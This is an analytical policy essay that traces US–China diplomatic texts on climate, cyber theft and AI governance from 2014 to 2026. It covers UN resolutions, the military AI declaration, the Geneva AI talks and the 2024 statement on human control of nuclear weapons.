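Early in 2014 a member of Stern's staff suggested that the two countries jointly announce their targets for the UN climate conference due in Paris the next year. Stern liked the idea but doubted China would want to stand beside the United States in front of other developing countries. In a joint statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2014) that February, the two governments agreed to use the climate working group they had set up in 2013 to share their plans for limiting emissions after 2020. The talks took nine months and did not leak. Each side chose its own target, but the target had to be one the other side's president could respectably endorse.

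Obama and Xi published the *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change* (2014) in Beijing on 12 November. It says that the United States "intends" to cut its emissions to 26–28 per cent below their 2005 level by 2025, and that China "intends" its carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030 and to get about 20 per cent of its energy from non-fossil sources by then. The White House fact sheet *U.S.-China Joint Announcement on Climate Change and Clean Energy Cooperation* (2014) notes that China had never before agreed to a peak. It also describes the American cuts as achievable under existing law, so Obama did not need new legislation from Congress.

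The announcement also offered a way round an old dispute. The 1992 UN climate convention gives countries "common but differentiated responsibilities", and many developing countries took this to mean that only the states classed as rich in 1992 had to cut emissions. Susan Biniaz, the State Department's lead climate lawyer, added the words "in light of different national circumstances" to this phrase. She told Darby (2015), in *Susan Biniaz talks to RTCC about six words*, that she had brought "many different options" to the talks with China.

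A month later, UN talks in Lima nearly collapsed over the same dispute. Many developing countries would not accept a preliminary draft that left out the principle of differentiated responsibilities, according to Beijing Review's *Looking Back at Xi's Displomacy* (2014). *Warming relationship between superpowers key as countries work towards global emissions deal* (King, 2014) reports that Stern and Xie met on Saturday afternoon, with the conference a day over schedule, and proposed their own sentence. It appears almost unchanged in the decision published by the UN climate body (UNFCCC, 2014).

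The sentence worked partly because governments could read it differently. India's environment minister said he "had what he wanted", since the principle was back in the text, while Stern thought the six new words undermined the 1992 list. In the negotiating room, China still supported India's demands for more references to differentiation, according to The Diplomat's *Lima Climate Change Optimism Returns to Earth* (2014). China's earlier agreement to the wording probably made it easier for developing countries to accept, because China was one of the strongest defenders of the old division.

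### What reached the Paris Agreement

In September 2015 Obama and Xi issued a longer statement, reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *U.S.-China Joint Presidential Statement on Climate Change* (2015), that covered the contents of the coming treaty. Several of its passages resemble ones in the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement*, which 195 countries negotiated that December.

| Subject | US–China text | Paris Agreement |
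|---|---|---|
| Differentiated duties | "in light of different national circumstances" (2014 and 2015) | "in the light of different national circumstances" (Articles 2 and 4) |
| Reporting and review | Flexibility for developing countries "that need it in light of their capacities" (2015) | Flexibility for those "that need it in the light of their capacities" (Article 13) |
| Adapting to climate change | "a key component of the long-term global response" (2015) | "a key component of and makes a contribution to the long-term global response" (Article 7) |
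| Money from countries outside the rich group | Encourages support from "other countries willing to do so" (2015) | "Other Parties are encouraged" to give support "voluntarily" (Article 9) |

The first row is the only one for which participants' accounts show the wording moving from the bilateral text into the UN talks. Negotiators had left Lima with 39 pages of options for the treaty, and the two governments may have taken some of their later language from UN drafts.

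The agreement makes reporting compulsory but leaves each country's target non-binding, which let Obama join by executive agreement, without a Senate vote. The final draft nearly upset this arrangement by saying that developed countries "shall" take on economy-wide emission targets, where every earlier draft had said "should". Stern's team and the French hosts spent 90 minutes persuading other delegations that the word was a mistake. Some suspected an American trick, and others wondered what they could get in return for allowing the correction. The Chinese delegation supported the Americans.

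On 3 September 2016 the two countries deposited with the UN secretary-general their instruments for joining the Paris Agreement. To enter into force, the agreement needed at least 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of world emissions, and the United States and China accounted for about 38 per cent. It entered into force on 4 November, less than eleven months after its adoption. The United States has since withdrawn twice, although Stern had said in December 2015 that he would be "stunned" if it walked away.

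### The 2015 pledge on trade secrets

The two governments agreed on the cyber pledge much faster, and under an open US threat. In 2015 the Obama administration prepared sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from hacking, and Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington two weeks before his state visit. Days before the summit, a commentary in Fortune (2015) predicted that any cyber agreement would leave out commercial theft.

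On 25 September Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking for commercial advantage, according to the transcript in Public Papers of the Presidents (2015). The full sentence, quoted by Conventus Law (2015), covers only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors", so it left both countries free to spy on each other's governments and armed forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* (2015) describes how they also agreed to answer requests for help with investigations and to review those answers at a high-level meeting twice a year. Neither accepted any inspection. Obama said, "The question now is, are words followed by actions?" and kept open the threat of sanctions, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Obama announces 'understanding'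 with China's Xi on cyber theft but remains wary*.

Other governments took up the pledge quickly. Britain obtained a similar promise from China in October. In November the G20 leaders, meeting in Antalya, Turkey, affirmed that no country "should conduct or support" such theft. They kept most of the American and Chinese wording but weakened "will" to "should" and dropped "knowingly". The G20 statement was not legally binding, and its signatories gave up little by agreeing to it, since few of them admitted to stealing trade secrets. Australia and Canada reached their own versions with China in 2017.

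In June 2016 the American security firm FireEye reported that successful break-ins by groups it believed to be based in China had dropped by about 90 per cent in two years. But the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganization of the Chinese military and earlier American pressure, including criminal charges against five Chinese officers in May 2014. Its count would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. Another firm, CrowdStrike, detected attempted intrusions at seven technology and pharmaceutical companies in the three weeks after the summit, beginning the next day.

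By 2018 the US government believed the theft had resumed. The US trade representative reported continuing Chinese intrusions into American companies, and Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China was well outside the terms of the 2015 agreement. That December the Justice Department charged two men with hacking on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security. They had allegedly broken into firms that run other companies' computer systems and used that access to reach the firms' clients in at least a dozen countries. Britain said the campaign violated both China's promise to Britain and the G20 commitment. China's foreign ministry called the charges fabricated, denied that China had ever supported the theft of trade secrets, and accused the United States of large-scale hacking.

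The pledge gave the two sides no way to settle such a dispute. They would have had to agree on who carried out an intrusion and why, and motive is hard to establish because stolen aircraft designs can help both an air force and a state-owned manufacturer. The pledge may well have reduced theft for a year or two. But the threat of sanctions had helped bring about the pledge, and that threat probably mattered less once Washington was imposing tariffs on Chinese goods anyway.

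### Cause or announcement

The case that the bilateral texts caused the multilateral ones is strongest for Lima, where a sentence from the joint announcement broke a deadlock in the negotiations. Stern also says officials from many countries told him that the 2014 announcement had convinced them a Paris deal would happen. By the time of the Paris conference, 186 countries had put forward targets. In The Wire China's *The Climate Contest* (2021), Thom Woodroofe of the Asia Society Policy Institute traced the "kernel of success for Kigali" on HFCs to Sunnylands.

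Others think the two presidents mostly announced what was already coming. Forest Trends' *How The Warsaw Climate Talks Spawned The New China-US Climate Deal* (2014) dates the real change to UN talks a year before the joint announcement, when negotiators replaced "commitments" with "contributions". China's target was also a smaller change than it looked. Studies cited in WRI's *The China-U.S. Climate Agreement* projected that, under existing policies, China's emissions would level off between 2030 and 2040 at 12–14 billion tonnes a year. A peak around 2030 at roughly 10 billion tonnes would be lower, but emissions could still rise until then.

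Yang makes the best argument of this kind because she compares two countries. The United States opened separate talks on HFCs with China and India in June 2013, and only China agreed at that point to use the Montreal Protocol. Yang attributes the difference largely to industry. Chinese manufacturers exported to rich countries and had begun adapting as soon as the first HFC proposal appeared in 2009, while Indian firms sold mainly at home. This explains why China moved further than India, but it explains the timing of China's move less well. Chinese diplomats kept objecting for four years after the companies began adapting, and stopped at a summit.

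The bilateral texts probably brought forward results that domestic interests had already made possible, but they did not produce the Paris Agreement by themselves. Stern had good reason to emphasize his own work with China, yet he said that "you can't get it done just on the back of the big boys". In the last weeks of the negotiations, the European Union, the Marshall Islands and the United States assembled a coalition of more than a hundred countries that pressed for stronger terms than some large developing countries wanted.

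### The conditions, and whether AI has them

The agreed climate steps suited both governments at home. Obama wanted an international success that did not depend on Congress. China had severe air pollution, and Xie saw the targets as a way to force economic reforms, according to a Caixin interview listed in *Anticipating COP 21, The US-China announcement on climate change* (2015). Neither side thought that phasing out a refrigerant could decide which of them would be the stronger power. Their aims overlapped less on cyber theft, and that promise held less well. The overlap on AI is narrow. Both governments want to hear about dangerous incidents, but Trump's wish to protect the American lead limits what else they could agree on.

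The climate negotiators, Stern and Xie, also knew each other well. They had met dozens of times since 2009 and visited each other's home towns before their governments announced targets together. The formal US–China AI dialogue began only in September 2026. Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which gives the AI talks a deadline like the leaders' meetings that forced decisions in 2013, 2014 and 2015.

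The earlier texts avoided intrusive inspection, which China had long resisted. Under the Paris Agreement, experts review national reports in a "non-intrusive, non-punitive manner". Governments could accept this because outsiders can estimate a country's emissions from its fuel use, and because cheating gives a country no sudden advantage over its rivals. To detect breaches of the cyber agreement, each side relied on its own intelligence services and security firms. An AI agreement to report incidents or compare testing methods could also work without intrusive inspection. A limit on training more capable models would be much harder to maintain without inspection, because a company can train a model in secret and a government might learn of the breach only after its rival had pulled ahead.

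## 2023 and 2024: rival AI initiatives and the first US–China talks

In 2023 and 2024, President Joe Biden's administration promoted AI texts in several forums at once, while China issued one broad statement of principles on AI and then brought part of it to the United Nations. US and Chinese officials met once to discuss AI, in Geneva, and produced no joint text. Six months later, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a short statement about nuclear weapons.

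### The American texts

The first US proposal concerned military AI. In February 2023, at a summit in The Hague, more than 60 governments, including the United States and China, signed a modest call for responsible military use of AI. The United States also presented its own framework there, while China recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

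The American framework became the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, whose revised version of November 2023 contains ten measures. The declaration is not legally binding. Governments that endorse it pledge to check that their military AI complies with international law and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential systems. They also pledge to test systems throughout their working lives and to keep the ability to respond to unintended behaviour, for example by switching a system off.

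Steene and Jenks (2023) show in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that much of the declaration came from existing American practice. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had worked on the declaration. The measure on bias follows one of the Defense Department's ethical principles, and the paper's example of senior oversight is a review that a Pentagon directive already required. The United States therefore had to change little to follow the declaration. The declaration also gives outsiders no right to inspect anything, since its auditing measure provides only for audits by a country's own defence personnel.

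Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), a legal survey, reports that the number later reached 54 and that the United States drafted and proposed the declaration on its own. China did not endorse it.

The United States also signed a binding AI treaty that it had not drafted. The Council of Europe, a human rights organization of 46 countries, adopted the convention in May 2024, and the United States signed it on 5 September, the day it opened for signature. Parties must ensure that activities involving AI are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States had joined the negotiations as an observer and pressed to limit the convention to public bodies. The final text lets each party decide how to deal with private companies and exempts national security. Biden left office without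 ratifying the convention.

In November 2024 the United States hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The network had nine member countries plus the European Union, and the United States was its first chair. Several members had tested the same Meta model to see whether their results would match. The network created no legal duties, but shared testing methods could later supply the definitions for a treaty. China was not a member, so it had no part in developing those methods.

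### China's Global AI Governance Initiative

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum in Beijing for partners in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme. The US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on selling AI chips to China the day before. A foreign ministry spokesperson described the Initiative as drawing up "blueprints" for international discussions and rule-making, according to China Daily's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023). On 23 October, China's UN ambassador sent the Initiative to the secretary-general and asked him to circulate it as a General Assembly document (Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*).

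The *Global AI Governance Initiative*, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in 2023, consists of a preamble and eleven short proposals. Under an early proposal on sovereignty, suppliers of AI products should "strictly abide by" the laws of the countries they sell to, and nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems and social order". Many governments worry about foreign disinformation and would welcome this proposal, but it would also support a government that wanted a foreign chatbot to follow its censorship rules. China's own 2023 rules on generative AI prohibit content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or damages the national image.

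The clause on equal rights gives every country, whatever its "size, strength, or social system", the same right to develop and use AI. China also called for sharing AI knowledge and releasing AI technologies under open-source terms. It opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' AI development, and "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. The Initiative does not name the United States, but a government that accepted this clause would find it hard to defend American chip controls. The promise of equal rights is attractive to a country with few chips and no frontier models, which would give up nothing by accepting it.

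On safety, China proposed tests based on levels of risk, with different rules for each level. It said developers should "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. These are serious aims, and American officials could have agreed with most of them. However, the Initiative does not define the risk levels, say who would run the tests, or explain what a developer should do if a model fails. It also does not reconcile human control with open-source release, even though developers cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

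The last proposal asks for a greater voice for developing countries and supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI. This was more ambitious than anything the Biden administration had offered, since none of the American texts proposed a global governing body. It was also vague, as China did not say what powers the institution would have. (The organization that China founded in 2026 is not part of the UN.)

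### Two resolutions at the United Nations

The United States and China each sponsored a General Assembly resolution on civilian AI in 2024. US diplomats spent nearly four months negotiating the American resolution, according to the White House's *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2024). Lederer (2024) reported in *The UN adopts a resolution* that they worked with more than 120 countries, including Russia, China and Cuba. The Assembly adopted the American resolution on 21 March and the Chinese one on 1 July, both without a vote.

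| | American resolution, March 2024 | Chinese resolution, July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI for development | Helping developing countries build AI capacity |
| Sponsors when tabled | 55, without China | 28, without the United States |
| Sponsors at adoption | The United States and 123 others, including China | More than 140, including the United States |
| Sponsored only this one | India, Philippines | Russia, Iran, Cuba |

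The sponsor lists come from the records of two UN General Assembly resolutions, the American-led *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) and the Chinese-led *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). The first American list included most of Europe, along with Japan, Brazil, South Africa and Kenya. China's first list included Iran, Syria and Venezuela, but also Indonesia, Nigeria and Egypt. Only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were on both. By adoption, many more states had sponsored each resolution, and China and the United States had each sponsored the other's.

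The American resolution is broader. In it, the UN General Assembly encourages governments to promote testing before systems go into use, ways for users and outsiders to report incidents, and labels for AI-generated content. It also calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot be operated in compliance with human rights law. Much of the rest concerns money, training and technology for poorer countries, which probably explains a good deal of its support. The resolution set out goals and principles but created no rules and began no process for drafting a binding agreement.

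China's resolution reused American language. Its first operative paragraph opens with the same promise as the American one, to "bridge the artificial intelligence and other digital divides between and within countries". It also adopts "safe, secure and trustworthy", a phrase from Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, and much of the definition that American diplomats had attached to it. This is a small example of the advantage of drafting first, because China started from words that the Assembly had already approved.

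China also left out or softened several of its own positions. The Initiative does not contain the phrase "human rights", but the Chinese-sponsored UN General Assembly resolution repeatedly reaffirms them. The resolution does not mention unilateral coercive measures or a new institution to govern AI, and instead calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, immediately used that phrase. In the same press conference, he thanked the United States for its "positive role" and condemned a proposed US rule restricting investment in Chinese AI (Lederer, 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). He argued that such measures would divide the world over AI standards.

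Lederer's conclusion that the two adoptions showed widespread support for American and Chinese leadership on AI seems too strong. Co-sponsoring a General Assembly resolution creates no legal duty, and adoption without a vote means only that no delegation insisted on one. The negotiations and the changes to the text are better evidence. Each government produced wording that its rival and most other states could accept, and China gave up some of its preferred language to do so. But neither had to accept anything about its companies' most advanced models or about chips, and both resolutions left out military AI.

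### What both signed at Bletchley

Britain wrote the one AI safety declaration that both the United States and China signed in this period. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 states and the European Union endorsed the declaration, which recognizes that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or by accident. They agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of these risks and to develop policies to address them, including safety tests, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The declaration assigns developers of frontier models a strong responsibility for safety. It does not require any government to block a model, disclose test results or report an incident.

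The next day, Britain, the United States and like-minded governments went further without China. They met leading AI companies and supported a role for governments in testing models before release. China attended the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. It had therefore recognized catastrophic risk in writing but remained outside the group developing tests for it.

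### The Geneva talks of May 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met at Woodside, California, in November 2023. Preparations took six months. Before the talks, the two sides described their purpose slightly differently. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) announced talks on "risk and safety". China's foreign ministry listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item was broad enough to include export controls.

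The delegations met on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which also included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

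Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The list of Chinese ministries suggests a more mixed delegation, although a diplomat responsible for relations with the United States led it. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) gives a similar account from four attendees, who recalled that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to export controls.

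Afterwards each government published its own summary. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" but said the Americans had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". China's version, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's readout*, expressed a "stern stance" on American restrictions and again proposed a leading role for the UN. The two governments issued no joint statement, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) observed that nobody had expected one. It is normal in diplomacy for a first meeting to end without results.

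Geopolitechs' *A few thoughts* judged a second meeting likely because both sides had committed to continuing what their presidents had agreed. In August 2024 Sullivan and China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, discussed holding one, but it never took place, and neither government gave a reason. The most plausible explanation is that they disagreed over the agenda. China wanted relief from export controls, and Washington would not trade chips for safety promises, so another meeting offered each side little beyond a repeat of the first. The American election also left less than six months to arrange one. The Singapore research institute RSIS (2024) had warned that May that a second Trump administration might suspend the talks. Formal discussion of AI risks stopped for two years, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

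### The nuclear statement of November 2024

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also agreed to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

Both governments had used similar wording before. The first version of the American military declaration, in February 2023, called for states to keep humans in control of "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The final *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* has no such clause. The Lima sentence revived the idea in a narrower form, covering the decision itself but not the systems that might inform it, such as software that analyses satellite data for signs of an attack. A president could therefore keep full control of the decision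 and still act on a false warning from a machine. The sentence on military AI resembles the Initiative of 2023, in which China had asked countries to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to AI in the military field. These similarities suggest that each government may have supplied part of the text.

The Lima statement came a year after the Woodside meeting and 21 months after the first American proposal. AI Safety in China credits the Geneva talks with producing the statement. The talks may have helped, but neither government's summary of them mentions nuclear weapons, and contacts between senior officials continued afterward.

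The statement is legally weak. Each government published the wording in its own account of the meeting, and they did not sign a common document. The statement is neither a treaty nor a binding executive agreement, and it has no provision for checking compliance. Checking would be difficult anyway, because each country would have to let a rival examine its nuclear command systems. The United States had already adopted the policy in 2022, so the pledge required little of it, but Xi had not publicly made such a promise before. The statement was mainly valuable as a precedent. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, later proposed extending it to Britain, France and Russia and taking it to the UN. The two governments did not issue another statement on military AI until 2026.

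### The two drafters at the end of 2024

Both governments clearly wanted international texts on AI, but it is less clear that either wanted an agreement that would restrict it. The United States supported China's resolution and signed a European convention, and China accepted human rights language and the nuclear pledge. These concessions were real but small. Washington kept tightening its chip controls, with another round in December 2024, and Beijing offered no limits on its own advanced models. Based on these two years, both passed the first test only for agreements that required little of them.

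China could more credibly claim to be able to bind itself and its companies. Its 2023 rules already applied to firms offering generative AI to the public, and its government was not about to change through an election. But the rules focused heavily on political content, and foreign governments could learn little about how Chinese developers were managing more dangerous capabilities. In the United States, Biden's executive order required developers of powerful systems to share safety test results with the government. But the order depended on presidential authority, and Trump, who had promised to repeal it, won the election eleven days before the Lima meeting.

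Neither the United States nor China could get the other to accept a substantial text. China stayed out of the military declaration, and the United States did not adopt China's Initiative, which implicitly condemned US trade policy. The only successes were two UN resolutions and a statement short enough to fit in a press summary. At the Geneva talks, the two governments had not agreed on what a longer text should cover.

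Other countries were more receptive to both. The military declaration attracted mainly American allies and partners, but the March resolution showed that the United States could also win over Africa and much of Asia when it spent months negotiating and wrote their interests into the draft. China's promise of equal rights appealed more obviously to developing countries, and its resolution gained slightly more sponsors. But China had not yet asked those countries to accept detailed rules on testing or incidents, where its own drafts were least detailed. The United States had more experience writing such provisions and was probably the better drafter at the end of 2024. However, any government that accepted an American text at that point risked the next president abandoning it in January 2025.

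## 2025 to early 2026: the United States rejects central AI governance

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, according to the encyclopedia entry *AI Action Plan*. This ended the order's requirement that American developers share safety test results with the government. American diplomats had already brought the order's phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" into a UN resolution, where it remained.

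### Vance in Paris

At the Paris summit in February 2025, part of the series that began at Bletchley, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". His four priorities, according to Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), were to make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI and help workers. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, as quoted by The Washington Times (2025). He also cautioned other governments against working on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries", according to Stancy's *'Deregulatory flavor'* (2025).

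More than 60 countries signed the Paris summit's joint statement, but the United States did not, the Associated Press (2025) reported. China signed, though nine months earlier in Seoul it had stayed out of a ministers' statement that the United States backed. The Paris text was not binding and dealt largely with access, ethics and sustainability, so signing it would have constrained the United States very little. Britain also refused to sign, but its government complained that the text was too vague on global governance and national security, while Vance objected to regulation itself.

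### The foreign policy in the AI Action Plan

The administration set out its policy more fully in July 2025, in the last chapter of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It complained that too many efforts by the UN, the OECD, the G7, the G20 and several technical bodies promoted burdensome regulation or vague "codes of conduct". It also said that Chinese companies had influenced some of this work to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

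The White House told the State and Commerce departments to use the American position in these bodies to promote innovation and "counter authoritarian influence". It did not conclude that the United States should leave them. The law firm Steptoe took this to mean that the administration expected China to fill any space the United States left.

The administration wanted much firmer commitments on export controls. It planned to press allies to copy American restrictions on advanced chips and the equipment for making them. If allies sold China what American firms could not, Washington could respond with tariffs or its "foreign direct product rule", under which it claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. In the plan, the administration also favoured agreements among small groups of countries, "avoiding the sole reliance on multilateral treaty bodies".

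Some analysts doubted that allies would go along with the plan. In comments published by CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, Geoff Gertz wrote that American trade policy had led partners to question whether they could trust the United States. They were also unsure about its chip policy, because it had recently reversed a ban on selling one Nvidia chip to China. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) pointed out that governments worried about their sovereignty could turn to free Chinese models such as Qwen and DeepSeek instead of signing a contract with an American supplier.

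### What Kratsios rejected

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, gave the best-known statement of the policy at a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025. Several earlier speakers had asked for the kind of international governance he rejected. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), Secretary-General António Guterres calls for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and Panama's foreign minister urges an international framework for developing and using AI. China's vice-minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke just before Kratsios. He supported a central role for the UN and condemned "erecting high fences around a small yard", a reference to American export controls.

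"We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control," Kratsios said, but accounts differ on what followed. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* has him rejecting centralized control "and" global governance of AI, which would rule out almost any worldwide arrangement. The UN's summary, *'Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It', Cautions Secretary-General*, has him rejecting centralized control "in" global governance of AI, which might leave room for a looser system. Kratsios was unambiguous on 20 February 2026 at the AI summit in New Delhi, where he led the American delegation and said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

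He did not reject agreements between governments. In the New York speech he praised the "cooperation of statesmen" and said that "dealmaking and diplomacy" could spread AI and bring shared prosperity and security. He also promised that AI used for national security would meet high standards of privacy, civil liberties and transparency, but he meant the standards in American law.

### An AI system to police the ban on biological weapons

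The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump made the General Assembly an offer that seemed to conflict with Kratsios's position. He promised that his administration would take charge of enforcing the Biological Weapons Convention and would build "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", and he hoped the UN would help. Russia called the idea "brilliant". The convention still has no inspectors, and the United States had opposed adding a verification system since 2001, when it refused to support a text that had taken years to negotiate, as Fluegel recalled in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (2025).

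The technical problem is that a laboratory can use the same equipment to make a vaccine or a weapon. Software could search scientific papers and trade records for signs of a hidden programme, but it could not easily determine why a laboratory was growing a particular microbe. It would also need data from inside laboratories, and governments would have to agree on who collected that data and who could see it. Fluegel found some specialists enthusiastic about AI but none who thought it could close the gap in the convention by itself. He advised diplomats to treat the speech as a political opening and act quickly. By early December 2025 he had seen no further action from Washington.

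The convention's members met in Geneva that month. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*, a blog post by a long-time observer of these meetings, reports that the United States submitted no working paper, but that Thomas DiNanno, an under secretary of state, spoke at a lunchtime event on 15 December. He suggested that AI could help governments fill in their yearly declarations, flag risky research and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He turned to verification in his last paragraph, where he asked for "new thinking" but did not mention AI. When an audience member asked how anyone would establish that an AI verifier worked, the post says, the speakers avoided the question.

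Other governments were also slowing the talks. Russia, despite its praise, blocked the agenda of the December meeting. But the United States still had not proposed a design when the members' working group met again in August 2026. The only working paper submitted by the opening came from Iran, and American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The group's next session begins on 7 December 2026. More than a year after the speech, Trump's proposal still has no draft. The subject would have been a good one for American leadership, since nearly every state already belongs to the convention and most of the working group wants to strengthen it.

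### Two votes against and 117 in favour

In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance without a vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The panel's forty experts summarize research on the opportunities and risks of AI once a year, and governments discuss them at the Dialogue, but neither can make rules.

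In February 2026, the Assembly might also have appointed the panel's experts without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded one. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid and not try to regulate technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Only Paraguay voted no with the United States. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and Ukraine said it supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee.

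The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia to approve the panel. About seventy states did not vote, so global support was somewhat weaker than the tally suggests. Even so, only one other country voted with the United States, whose administration had set out to counter Chinese influence at the UN.

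### The texts Washington did write

The United States kept drafting texts during this period, but on trade and technology rather than safety. In July 2025 Trump signed an executive order on exporting what CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls "the American AI Technology Stack". A *full stack* is everything a country needs to use AI: chips, data centres, models, applications and the technical standards that make them work together. Groups of American companies propose packages, and the government helps finance the ones it selects and win foreign buyers for them. The Commerce Department opened the first call for proposals on 1 April 2026. According to the America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*, the government's help may include persuading other countries against burdensome regulation.

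Exporting American AI packages could give the United States some of a drafter's influence without a negotiation. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power Shifts* notes that the order aimed to spread American standards and governance models along with American products. A ministry that builds its services on an American package will probably adopt the testing methods and security rules that come with it. But a contract imposes obligations on the buyer without binding the US government, and it gives the buyer no way to propose amendments.

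The second project was Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the supply of minerals, energy, chips and computing power that AI requires. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea signed its declaration with the United States in December 2025, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). The *Pax Silica Declaration* describes the governments' cooperation with the verbs "encourage", "seek" and "intend", and imposes no dated or measurable duty on them. It calls for reducing "excessive dependencies" and protecting sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". It does not name China, but it is hard to think of another country to which all its complaints about overcapacity, dumping and dependence would apply.

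At the group's second summit, in June 2026, the United States offered a separate text to a wider set of economies, and 35 signed. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* favours a "pro-growth regulatory environment" and contains no commitment on testing or incidents. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who presented it, said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

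In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports complaints that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. But its growth shows that Washington could still write a text and find signatories quickly when it offered investment and technology, though the signatories did not necessarily share its view of the UN. Australia, Israel and South Korea, three of the founding members, joined a European Union statement welcoming the UN panel in February 2026, and Britain also spoke in support of the panel.

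### A regulator, a rule or a deal

The administration's response to international AI agreements depended on the kind of agreement, though Kratsios's words can easily be read as rejecting all of them. After his speech, Axios (2025) warned that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters.

The United States consistently opposed a world regulator and treated even an advisory panel as a step towards one. In September 2026 Trump told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The same month, a White House official said the United States would ask the G20 not to create new bodies to oversee AI, Stan reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (2026).

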